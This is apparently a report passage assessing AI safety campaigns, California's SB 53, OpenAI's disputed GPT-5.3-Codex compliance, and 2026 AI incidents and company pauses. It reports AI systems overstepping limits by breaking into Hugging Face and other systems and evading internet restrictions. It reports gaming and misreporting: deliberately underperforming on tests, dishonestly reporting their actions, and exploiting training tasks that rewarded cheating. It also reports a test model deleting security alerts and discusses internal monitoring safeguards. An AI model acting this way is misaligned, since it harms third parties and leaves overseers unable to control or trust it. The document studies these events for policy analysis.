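Leading the Future has since reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026, while committees that favour AI safety rules have become a major source of election money, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The article presents the fund as facing voters who want AI regulated. There is no evidence that The Midas Project's investigations put donors off.

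### Why investigate a political network?

The Midas Project asked Cognition for a safety policy, which only Cognition could provide. Investigating hidden political influence doesn't require the target's cooperation, because a fake account loses most of its value once readers know who runs it. For these investigations, the group therefore doesn't need the power to hurt its target that Johnston's cost rule requires.

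But the work also lacks what made the egg campaigns effective. Leading the Future faces no stated demand that it could meet to end the criticism, and it publishes no pledge that campaigners could check later. Its contractors can open new accounts under other names, so exposing one campaign may lead them to hide the next more carefully instead of running it honestly.

These articles carry more legal risk than a tracker because they suggest, sometimes without proof of payment, that named people and firms took part in undisclosed campaigns. That is risky for a group that insurers had refused to cover the previous autumn.

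The Midas Project does not seem to have explained publicly why it widened its work. Johnston's article on the Florida bill comes closest to giving a reason. He points out that a television advert against a bill must say who paid for it and a super PAC must report its spending, but a paid influencer's post looks exactly like a sincere opinion. He thinks the public cannot have an honest debate about AI without knowing which speakers are paid.

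The change also fits Johnston's original preference for regulation over voluntary promises. By 2026, legislators were considering many more AI bills and the industry was spending heavily to influence them, so he had good reason to track that spending.

Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safety rules, has passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Voters who see the resulting adverts can't find out who paid for them either.

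## What happened when a campaigner alleged a breach of California's AI safety law?

In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, which had been in force for less than six weeks. Before SB 53, the group could only publicise a company's broken safety promises, as it did with its trackers, but now it could also claim that a company had broken the law.

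### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States and a milder successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers". Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these are companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, or have started to, and whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must:

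- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with its reasons
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and what else it did to follow the framework (a system card is enough)
- make no materially false or misleading statement about these risks or about whether it follows the framework
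- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally
- report critical safety incidents to the same office, normally within 15 days

Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The law covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without human supervision, and models that escape control.

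The law lists the topics that a company's framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards and internal use, but lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards. A company whose framework contains few commitments can therefore comply without doing much.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The maximum is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of even the smallest company covered by these duties. In the earlier invented example, where a three-month delay cost an AI company $700 million, the company would have to expect 700 violations at the maximum penalty before the fines alone justified the delay. It is unclear how a court would count violations if a company used a model for months without a promised safeguard.

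### What a campaigner can do with the law

A campaigner can't sue under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services must let the public report critical safety incidents, but a broken promise is not in itself an incident. Most incidents the law defines involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A campaigner can still write to the attorney general, who has no duty under the law to investigate or reply.

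Outsiders also have little access to evidence. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers hire independent auditors every year from 2030 to check whether they had followed their own safety rules, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Legislators removed that requirement. The summaries of internal risks that companies send to the state are exempt from California's public records law.

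The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. A public accusation might encourage one of them to come forward, which would be more useful to an investigator than anything a campaigner can find on a company's website.

SB 53 also makes it riskier for a company to deny an accusation, because a misleading denial could be a second violation. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

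### The case against GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Under its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI uses this rating for models that could make large-scale hacking much easier, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

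OpenAI was not certain that the model could do this, but gave the rating as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. In one test, a set of attacks on simulated networks, the model completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets three main requirements for a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI must secure the model against theft, protect it against misuse when outsiders can use it, and have safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". The last requirement covers harm a model causes by itself. For example, a model that is good at hacking and works inside OpenAI might be able to switch off the systems that monitor it.

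OpenAI described its safeguards against misuse at length but had much less to report about internal use. For five months it had been monitoring how its staff used such models, but only after the fact, so the monitoring could not stop harm as it happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal risks, the document in which it explains why its safeguards are sufficient.

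The Midas Project concluded that OpenAI had triggered the requirement for misalignment safeguards and had not met it. If so, OpenAI would have violated SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

Nolan said OpenAI needed the missing safeguards before deployment. But the requirement applies to large-scale use inside the company, so OpenAI could have broken it without releasing the model. OpenAI's framework did not define "large-scale". The company's monitoring covered all internal use of Codex through its standard tools, which suggests that the use was extensive. Its published defence did not depend on whether the use was large-scale.

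OpenAI had itself raised the problem in the system card, where it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Readers might think the framework required misalignment safeguards for any internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

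OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, which measure related skills, and that its internal experts agreed.

### Which reading fits the framework?

| Point in dispute | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | System card, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI needs misalignment safeguards | When a model rated High in cybersecurity is in large-scale internal use | Only if the model also has long-range autonomy |
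| How autonomy matters | It is part of the risk, and its absence is one way to meet the safeguards standard | It decides whether the safeguards are needed at all |
| How to show that a model lacks autonomy | Evaluations of long-range autonomy | Proxy tests, because OpenAI had no robust evaluations |

OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework. A table sets out the requirements, listing the risks that each level of ability creates and the safeguards that OpenAI will use. For cybersecurity, OpenAI listed two risks. Criminals could carry out more attacks, or a model could get around OpenAI's own controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Only the second risk involves a misaligned model, so the misalignment safeguards were presumably meant for it. OpenAI also said it chooses safeguards by first identifying how a harm could plausibly happen. If the harm requires autonomy and the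 model has none, there would be little harm for the safeguards to prevent.

However, OpenAI did not include that condition about autonomy in the requirement itself. It could easily have done so, since it included others, such as "for external deployment" and "for large-scale internal deployment". That column's heading calls the safeguards "guidelines", but each of the three items begins with "Require". OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that its thresholds "map to specific operational commitments".

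The framework's appendix is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists five claims that OpenAI could use to show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough, and one of them is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. That claim would be pointless if only autonomous models needed misalignment safeguards, because any model it applied to would already be exempt.

OpenAI described the appendix as illustrative, so it doesn't settle the dispute. The Midas Project's reading fits the wording better, though OpenAI's is a plausible account of what the company meant. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis written before the dispute, interpreted the requirement as The Midas Project did, but qualified that interpretation with "probably".

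Nathan Calvin of Encode did not think the wording was ambiguous. He complained that OpenAI had neither admitted breaking its plan nor updated it before the release. He was not a neutral observer, since Encode had campaigned for SB 53 and clashed with OpenAI over the subpoena.

Johnston told Nolan that the violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding a few words to its framework before the release, so a victory for The Midas Project might only have led the company to clarify the wording, without adding any safeguards.

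### Did the model lack long-range autonomy?

Even on The Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have met the requirement under the appendix by showing that the model lacked autonomy, so the quality of OpenAI's evidence matters on both readings.

That evidence was limited. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and no firm threshold for it. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer.

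Some results in the same system card suggest that the model could work by itself for a long time. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, saw it make progress on difficult hacking tasks for tens of hours. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log file, used it to enter the alert system and deleted the alerts. The model had been instructed to attack the network, so this is not evidence that it would do the same to OpenAI without being told to. But the misalignment safeguards are meant to deal with abilities such as getting around a monitoring system.

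The Midas Project also pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less capable model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

Other results support OpenAI. Irregular, a security company, tested whether the model could plan and carry out multi-stage attacks under realistic conditions, and the model solved none of the challenges. In Irregular's other tests, it often gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy is also demanding. A model must be able to complete something like a severe cyberattack without direction, deceiving people if necessary, which is harder than working for many hours on a problem that an expert has chosen.

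OpenAI may therefore have been right about the model. But Apollo Research, which tested it for deception and sabotage, warned that the model's improved skills might reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model can't do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy was of this kind. Apollo also found that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry, which is a reason to be careful about any test a model appears to fail.

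OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent even though it had no test that could reliably rule it out. OpenAI could reply that the model had passed its hacking tests, which was at least some evidence for the High rating. Still, by OpenAI's own account, the two abilities together make internal use dangerous, so one would expect similar caution about both.

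The lack of a good test goes back to April 2025, when OpenAI moved long-range autonomy to a list of "research categories" because it did not think it understood the danger well enough to track formally. Zvi strongly disliked the change, arguing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that autonomy was developing too fast to be treated this way. On OpenAI's reading, a safeguard that SB 53 makes binding depends on an ability that OpenAI has no settled way to measure, so it would be very hard for an outsider to prove a violation.

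### What came of the allegation

A representative of California's attorney general told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI, but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Law enforcement agencies commonly give this answer, and it doesn't indicate how strong the case is.

Nolan's article mentions only a public allegation, so it is unclear whether The Midas Project also sent the attorney general a formal complaint. It is also unclear whether the attorney general investigated later in 2026.

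If the case reached a court, the ambiguity would help OpenAI more against a charge of making misleading statements, which has a good-faith exception, than against a charge of failing to follow the framework, which doesn't. A judge would still have to decide what the framework required. The state might also know more than the campaigners do, because OpenAI has to send it summaries of its assessments of internal risks.

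OpenAI had promised in the system card to clarify its intended meaning in future versions of the framework. It made this promise before the allegation became public, so it was not conceding to The Midas Project. Keeping the promise would also mean writing the condition about autonomy into the text, which would make the requirement weaker than the one The Midas Project wanted OpenAI to follow.

By August, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The article attributes this to a long-running breakout by OpenAI's agents before they hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the company's work on stronger safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and to early signs that its next model, Astra, might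 reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had said in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. It therefore had good reasons for a rewrite without pressure from The Midas Project, and it is uncertain whether the rewrite changed the disputed sentence.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web described OpenAI as the first major AI developer to request changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. It also wanted developers to be required to monitor those models for serious incidents, such as a model breaking through another company's security and exposing confidential information, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

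The Hugging Face attack had exposed this gap. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic damage, and a hack can be serious without doing either. The attack fell outside the law's reporting and enforcement rules, so OpenAI disclosed it without being required to by the law.

OpenAI's request for more regulation was a change of position. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, which conflicts with Jason Kwon's claim that it never opposed the bill. The Next Web also describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI once opposed, but reports only that OpenAI fought SB 1047 and then did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it.

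Calvin found it "a little funny" that OpenAI now spoke of supporting SB 53, but he welcomed the request. He thought the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers, and that hearing it from OpenAI helped.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring. He also thought such protections might be necessary. Small start-ups would be exempt, however, if the rules applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as most of SB 53's duties do.

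OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, and it was doubtful whether legislators would have time to act on it. OpenAI did not say what it would do if they did not pass the changes.

Nothing public connects the request to The Midas Project's allegation. Both concern the dangers of what a model might do before or apart from its public release, but OpenAI made the request more than six months after the allegation and about a month after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had said that attack and the early signs about Astra prompted its work on safeguards. Neither The Next Web nor Quiroz-Gutierrez mentioned the allegation. The attack made The Midas Project's concern about internal safeguards look more reasonable, because OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment inside the company. But it did not show that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-5.3-Codex.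 Whether it had still depends on what the framework required in February.

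## Did companies change because of the campaigns?

AI companies have changed some of the things that campaigners complained about, but they may have had other reasons for doing so. In his study of the egg campaigns, Šimčikas accounted for this by subtracting the hens that would have become cage-free without the campaigns. Campaigners have won too little from AI companies for a similar calculation, so each change has to be judged separately.

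### Four tests of attribution

Timing is the easiest test to apply. A change that comes weeks after a campaign is more likely to have been caused by it than one that comes a year later. But the timing can be a coincidence. Cognition published its acceptable use policy twelve weeks after The Midas Project's launch, probably because it wanted to sell to larger businesses.

It also helps to check whether the change matched what the campaign asked for. The more specific the request, the less likely the company is to have made the same change by coincidence.

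Statements by a company or its staff about why it changed are also evidence. If executives say that critics prompted a change, that is strong evidence by Johnston's cost rule, because admitting it could make them look like an easy target. For the same reason, their silence is only weak evidence that critics had no influence.

The last test is whether companies under no pressure made the same changes. Magic is the clearest example, because it published a safety policy that nobody had campaigned for. Such comparisons are rare, because by 2025 most of the leading AI companies were under some outside pressure.

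A campaign deserves credit for a change if the company's response indicates that the campaign influenced it, and partial credit if the campaign probably contributed but something else had more influence. "Not shown" means there is no good public evidence of an effect, though the campaign may still have had one.

| Change | Soon after the pressure? | Did it match the ask? | What the company said or did | Comparison with other companies | Verdict |
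|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restores a list of promises to its website, 2025 | Yes, within months | Yes, though there was no formal ask | A co-founder answered the complaint and promised a fix | None available | Credited |
| Google names testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro and admits late government testing, August 2025 | Yes | Partly | It answered a journalist who had PauseAI's letter | Meta and xAI had published less | Credited |
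| Build American AI admits that a vendor ran fake accounts, June 2026 | Yes | There was no ask | It responded to the exposé | None available | Credited |
| OpenAI says its nonprofit will keep control, May 2025 | Yes | Mostly | It gave California's attorney general its fullest answers | No competitor had the same structure | Partly credited |
| OpenAI accepts terms on safety and the nonprofit's powers, October 2025 | Yes | Partly | It settled them with the attorneys general | No competitor had the same structure | Partly credited |
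| Google reports sooner on Gemini 3 Pro and names testers, late 2025 | Within a few months | Partly | No known statement about PauseAI | SB 53 was about to require reports from all large developers | Partly credited |
| OpenAI drops threats to former employees' equity, 2024 | Press reports came first | Partly | It backed down once the threats were public | None available | Not shown |
| Cognition publishes an acceptable use policy, 2024 | Yes | No | Only Johnston linked the two | Competitors had similar documents | Not shown |
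| Google publishes tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, April 2025 | No, PauseAI protested in June | Partly | It had already promised a report | OpenAI had also published late | Not shown |
| xAI publishes a finished safety policy, August 2025 | Three months after its missed deadline | Partly | No known statement about critics | Other Seoul signatories had already published | Not shown |
| Hassabis says he is open to a conditional pause, January 2026 | Four months after the hunger strike | Partly | He made no firm commitment | Company heads had discussed the idea before | Not shown |
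| OpenAI promises to clarify its safety framework, February 2026 | No, the promise came first | No | It said its wording was ambiguous | None available | Not shown |
| OpenAI asks California for a stronger SB 53, August 2026 | Six months after the allegation | Partly | It had just had a serious security incident | It was the first major developer to ask | Not shown |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August and September 2026 | Partly | Partly | It cited incidents and its own tests | Anthropic paused some work too | Not shown |
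| Anthropic pauses some evaluations and training, 2026 | No clear link | Partly | It cited incidents and flawed training tasks | OpenAI paused some work too | Not shown |
| Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit outside evaluators, September 2026 | Two years after a petition | Partly | OpenAI cited a White House accord | OpenAI followed Anthropic | Not shown |

Campaigners can claim three changes: a restored web page, an answer to a journalist and an admission. In each case, they had a specific fact or question that was awkward to ignore, and responding required very little of the other side.

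OpenAI's restructuring matters far more, but campaigners have to share the credit there with two attorneys general. *Your impact update*, from the campaign group Ekō, tells supporters that pressure from its members "forced major concessions", including a meeting every six months between an OpenAI board member and California's attorney general. Ekō had put up a Times Square billboard of Altman and left flyers outside the offices of the attorneys general. It was pressing the right people, but an attorney general could easily have thought of asking for regular meetings without a campaign. Letters or notes from the two offices that cited the campaigners' arguments would make Ekō's claim much stronger.

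Of the changes partly credited to campaigns, the evidence is weakest for Google's reporting on Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI had asked for timely reports, but Google also knew that SB 53 would require them within weeks.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work

The most disruptive changes for companies came in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the company immediately stopped using its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then let the work resume case by case. On 7 August it announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

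OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that experts estimated the company had spent $4–15 million on computing just to investigate the hack. Even the lower figure is more than 50 times The Midas Project's 2024 income.

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. According to Forlini, OpenAI's safety policy also committed it to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level. The policy seems to have helped hold back a valuable model, which is encouraging for anyone who campaigns for such policies. But OpenAI already had a safety policy when The Midas Project launched, so the group can't take credit for its existence.

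OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. It then scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal's report, the model was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Altman called the decision normal business, because users would not have liked the model.

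Anthropic's slowdown began before the summer's incidents. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month in April because it was producing flawed tasks faster than it could check them. Some of the flawed tasks rewarded models for cheating. During the freeze, the company flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using.

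The July hack led Anthropic to search its records, and it found three cases of its models getting into real computer systems without permission. Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident in August. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. By the end of August, it had resumed most of this work.

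These pauses were much narrower than what PauseAI wants. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said that neither company was stopping. The pauses do fit Johnston's cost rule, under which fear of an expensive accident can be reason enough to hold back, and in 2026 such accidents had already started.

### Did outsiders contribute?

The best evidence that companies changed because of the campaigns is a Fortune article published on 25 July, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement about Astra. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quoted Johnston and Encode's general counsel, who both thought that a model involved in the hack had met OpenAI's definition of Critical. The general counsel also asked whether OpenAI would put matching safeguards in place before going further.

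Thirteen days later, OpenAI made a similar judgement about a different model, Astra, which it said had played no part in the hack. OpenAI was running its own tests and had the attack's records, which gave it stronger reasons to worry than the two quotations in the magazine article. The article may have made it more embarrassing to rate Astra any lower. An email or a former employee's account of how OpenAI chose the rating could show this, but none is public.

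Campaigners may also have influenced companies less directly, through public opinion. The writer Jasmine Sun said on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* that news of the hack had reached a public already angry about data centres, and that worries about safety had merged with that anger. She credited Senator Bernie Sanders more than anyone with persuading the left that the danger was real. Groups that had been repeating the warning for years presumably helped people make sense of the news, but their warnings had not been enough without the hack.

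PauseAI made a similar point about policymakers in a fundraising appeal, writing that they face no group of voters who care about existential risk. A member of the European Parliament had told PauseAI that she agreed with it but could not act without public support.

Governments had more direct ways to press companies. In June and July, the Trump administration restricted several releases. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. After the hack, Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* reported that Trump was considering further controls. A company that expects an official to block its next model has a stronger reason to be careful than any petition could give it.

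### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the hack, employees of competing AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to create tools for slowing AI development, in case they are needed. They did not ask any company to slow down. According to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 people signed the statement.

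The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. An early count that Zvi quotes, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. xAI was notably absent.

Johnston had hoped that employees would put pressure on their companies from the inside, but the letter that employees signed put little pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories and their employers were together asking the government to solve a problem that neither could solve alone.

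The letter can't have caused OpenAI's first restrictions, which came before it. Anthropic mentions the letter in its August post, but only where it discusses coordination between companies. It gives other reasons for its own pauses.

There is also no sign that a campaign group organised the letter. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Johnston as an outside commentator. Johnston called the agreement between bitter rivals "striking" and a warning that people should heed, but did not claim any part in the letter.

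Pause groups have a somewhat better claim to credit for the idea behind the letter. Axios observed that a cause once led by sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres now had company co-founders behind it. But the signatories avoided the word "pause". Zvi thought that "pacing" let people sign who would never have signed a call for a pause. This is consistent with the radical flank effect, since years of marches for a full stop may have made a request for tools look moderate. It is equally consistent with the opposite explanation, that employees could act only once they had distanced themselves from the marchers. Interviews with signatories about what changed their minds, or early drafts of the letter, would help to decide between the two.

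### Outside evaluators

In September, Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Townhall's *Dario Amodei Wants His Woke Globalist Friends to Police AI* (2026) is hostile but quotes his main terms, "embedded third-party evaluators" with "employee-like access". According to The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), Anthropic had just arranged for METR to spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. Both outlets object that METR has close personal ties to Anthropic. METR denies that these ties make it less independent.

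Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms for Apollo, which will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether OpenAI would notice.

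Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

The 2024 petition against OpenAI and the marchers of March 2026 had both asked for outside auditors, but there is no sign that either influenced these promises. OpenAI presented the November agreements as a way to keep its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes internal and external review, as Zvi's *A 'Morally Binding' White House Accord on AI Safety* describes. Altman made his original promise in response to Anthropic's.

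State lawmakers had also been pressing the companies. On 4 September, the sponsors of three state AI laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a way to pace development together (New York State Assembly, 2026). Amodei published his proposal eight days later. The lawmakers' statement came closer to the proposal than any campaign did, though an essay of that kind may well take longer than eight days to plan.

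One company made a promise and a competitor matched it within the day, which is the race to the top that Johnston wanted. But a chief executive seems to have started it without Johnston's involvement.

### Weaker promises to pause

Companies became more careful in some ways, but they also withdrew the promises that would have bound them most. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now made a pause conditional on what competitors did. The reviewers described this as moving the goalposts and thought it had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

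Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The panel was not neutral, since it included Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, and several researchers known for their concern about advanced AI. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the pauses that followed.

Anthropic dropped its pledge but also made new commitments. GovAI noted that the company did not lower any existing safeguard. It added regular reports on overall risk and promised to match competitors' safeguards that were more effective and similar in cost. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal post accompanying the change, pointed out that the old policy had always allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible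 Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders still concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and some decided that no company's safety commitments were worth anything.

There is no sign that campaigners tried to stop the change beforehand. They may not have known about it, since Anthropic (2026) announced and released the new version on the same day. Afterwards, The Midas Project criticised it in Model Republic, and Stop The AI Race marched past Anthropic's office to ask for the group's conditional pause. In one respect this demand was weaker than the old policy, under which Anthropic would have had to pause even if nobody else did.

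The index came closest to making a proper campaign demand. Its reviewers recommended that Anthropic reverse the change and that Google DeepMind reverse its own "backsliding", but they set no deadline or penalty. Nobody seems to have created anything like The Humane League's tool for writing to executives about egg pledges that companies have dropped.

A campaign might not have worked, because Anthropic feared falling behind its competitors, and by the cost rule that fear outweighs almost any bad publicity. The promises were also a poor guide to behaviour, since Anthropic paused some of its training six months after dropping its pledge.

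The index reports that five companies published more detailed safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The timing suggests that laws did more than campaigns to improve the frameworks.

Outside grading may have had some effect of its own. Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies had answered the institute's survey for the first time. Five of nine answered it in the 2026 edition. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He has an interest in thinking so, and filling in a survey takes little effort. A company document that set a better grade as a goal, followed by a change that raised the grade, would be real evidence of an effect.

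### The campaigners' reply

Campaigners can fairly answer that they have had very little money. The Midas Project told donors that it had built a foundation similar to that of new groups with ten times its budget. A donor also doesn't need proof of an effect, only a good enough chance of one. Suppose a donor thinks a certain safeguard is worth $5 million to the world, and a group spends $75,000 campaigning for it. The campaign is worth paying for if the chance that it makes the difference is above

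$75,000 ÷ $5,000,000 = 1.5%

The figures are invented, but they show how a cheap campaign can be worth running even if it will probably fail. The argument's weakness is that the record is too short to distinguish a 1.5% chance from a 0.1% chance, whereas Šimčikas had more than a thousand pledges to work with. To support the claim, campaigners would need to press several similar companies and compare them with others they had left alone.

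They can also argue that the method is slow. Nearly all American laying hens were still in cages when The Humane League was eleven years old. If The Midas Project is building the kind of reputation that frightened food companies, later targets should answer sooner and concede more in private. One small sign of this is that Cognition ignored the group's emails in 2024, while Google's press office answered its questions twice in 2026. A company agreeing to a request before the campaign became public would be much better evidence, though the public would know only if the group disclosed it afterwards.

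The best-supported claim is that campaigners supply information that other people use. Journalists used The Midas Project's findings on xAI's missed deadline and on GPT-5.3-Codex. There is less evidence that lawmakers use this information, since no legislator appears to have said that a tracker influenced a bill. A statement from a bill's sponsor or a reference in a committee's analysis would be enough to show that one did.

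Finally, campaigners can say that companies would have behaved worse if nobody had been watching. This may be true, but it is the hardest claim to test because it concerns things that did not happen. The best evidence would be a draft policy that a company strengthened because it expected criticism, or testimony from the people who wrote the policy.

A rougher check is to compare companies that get a lot of scrutiny with those that get little. Mistral and DeepSeek, which campaigners have mostly not targeted, both failed the July index, and neither had published a full safety framework. Their results fit the claim that campaigns change companies. But xAI also failed, and fell from fourth place to seventh, after more than a year of critical reports from watchdogs and journalists.
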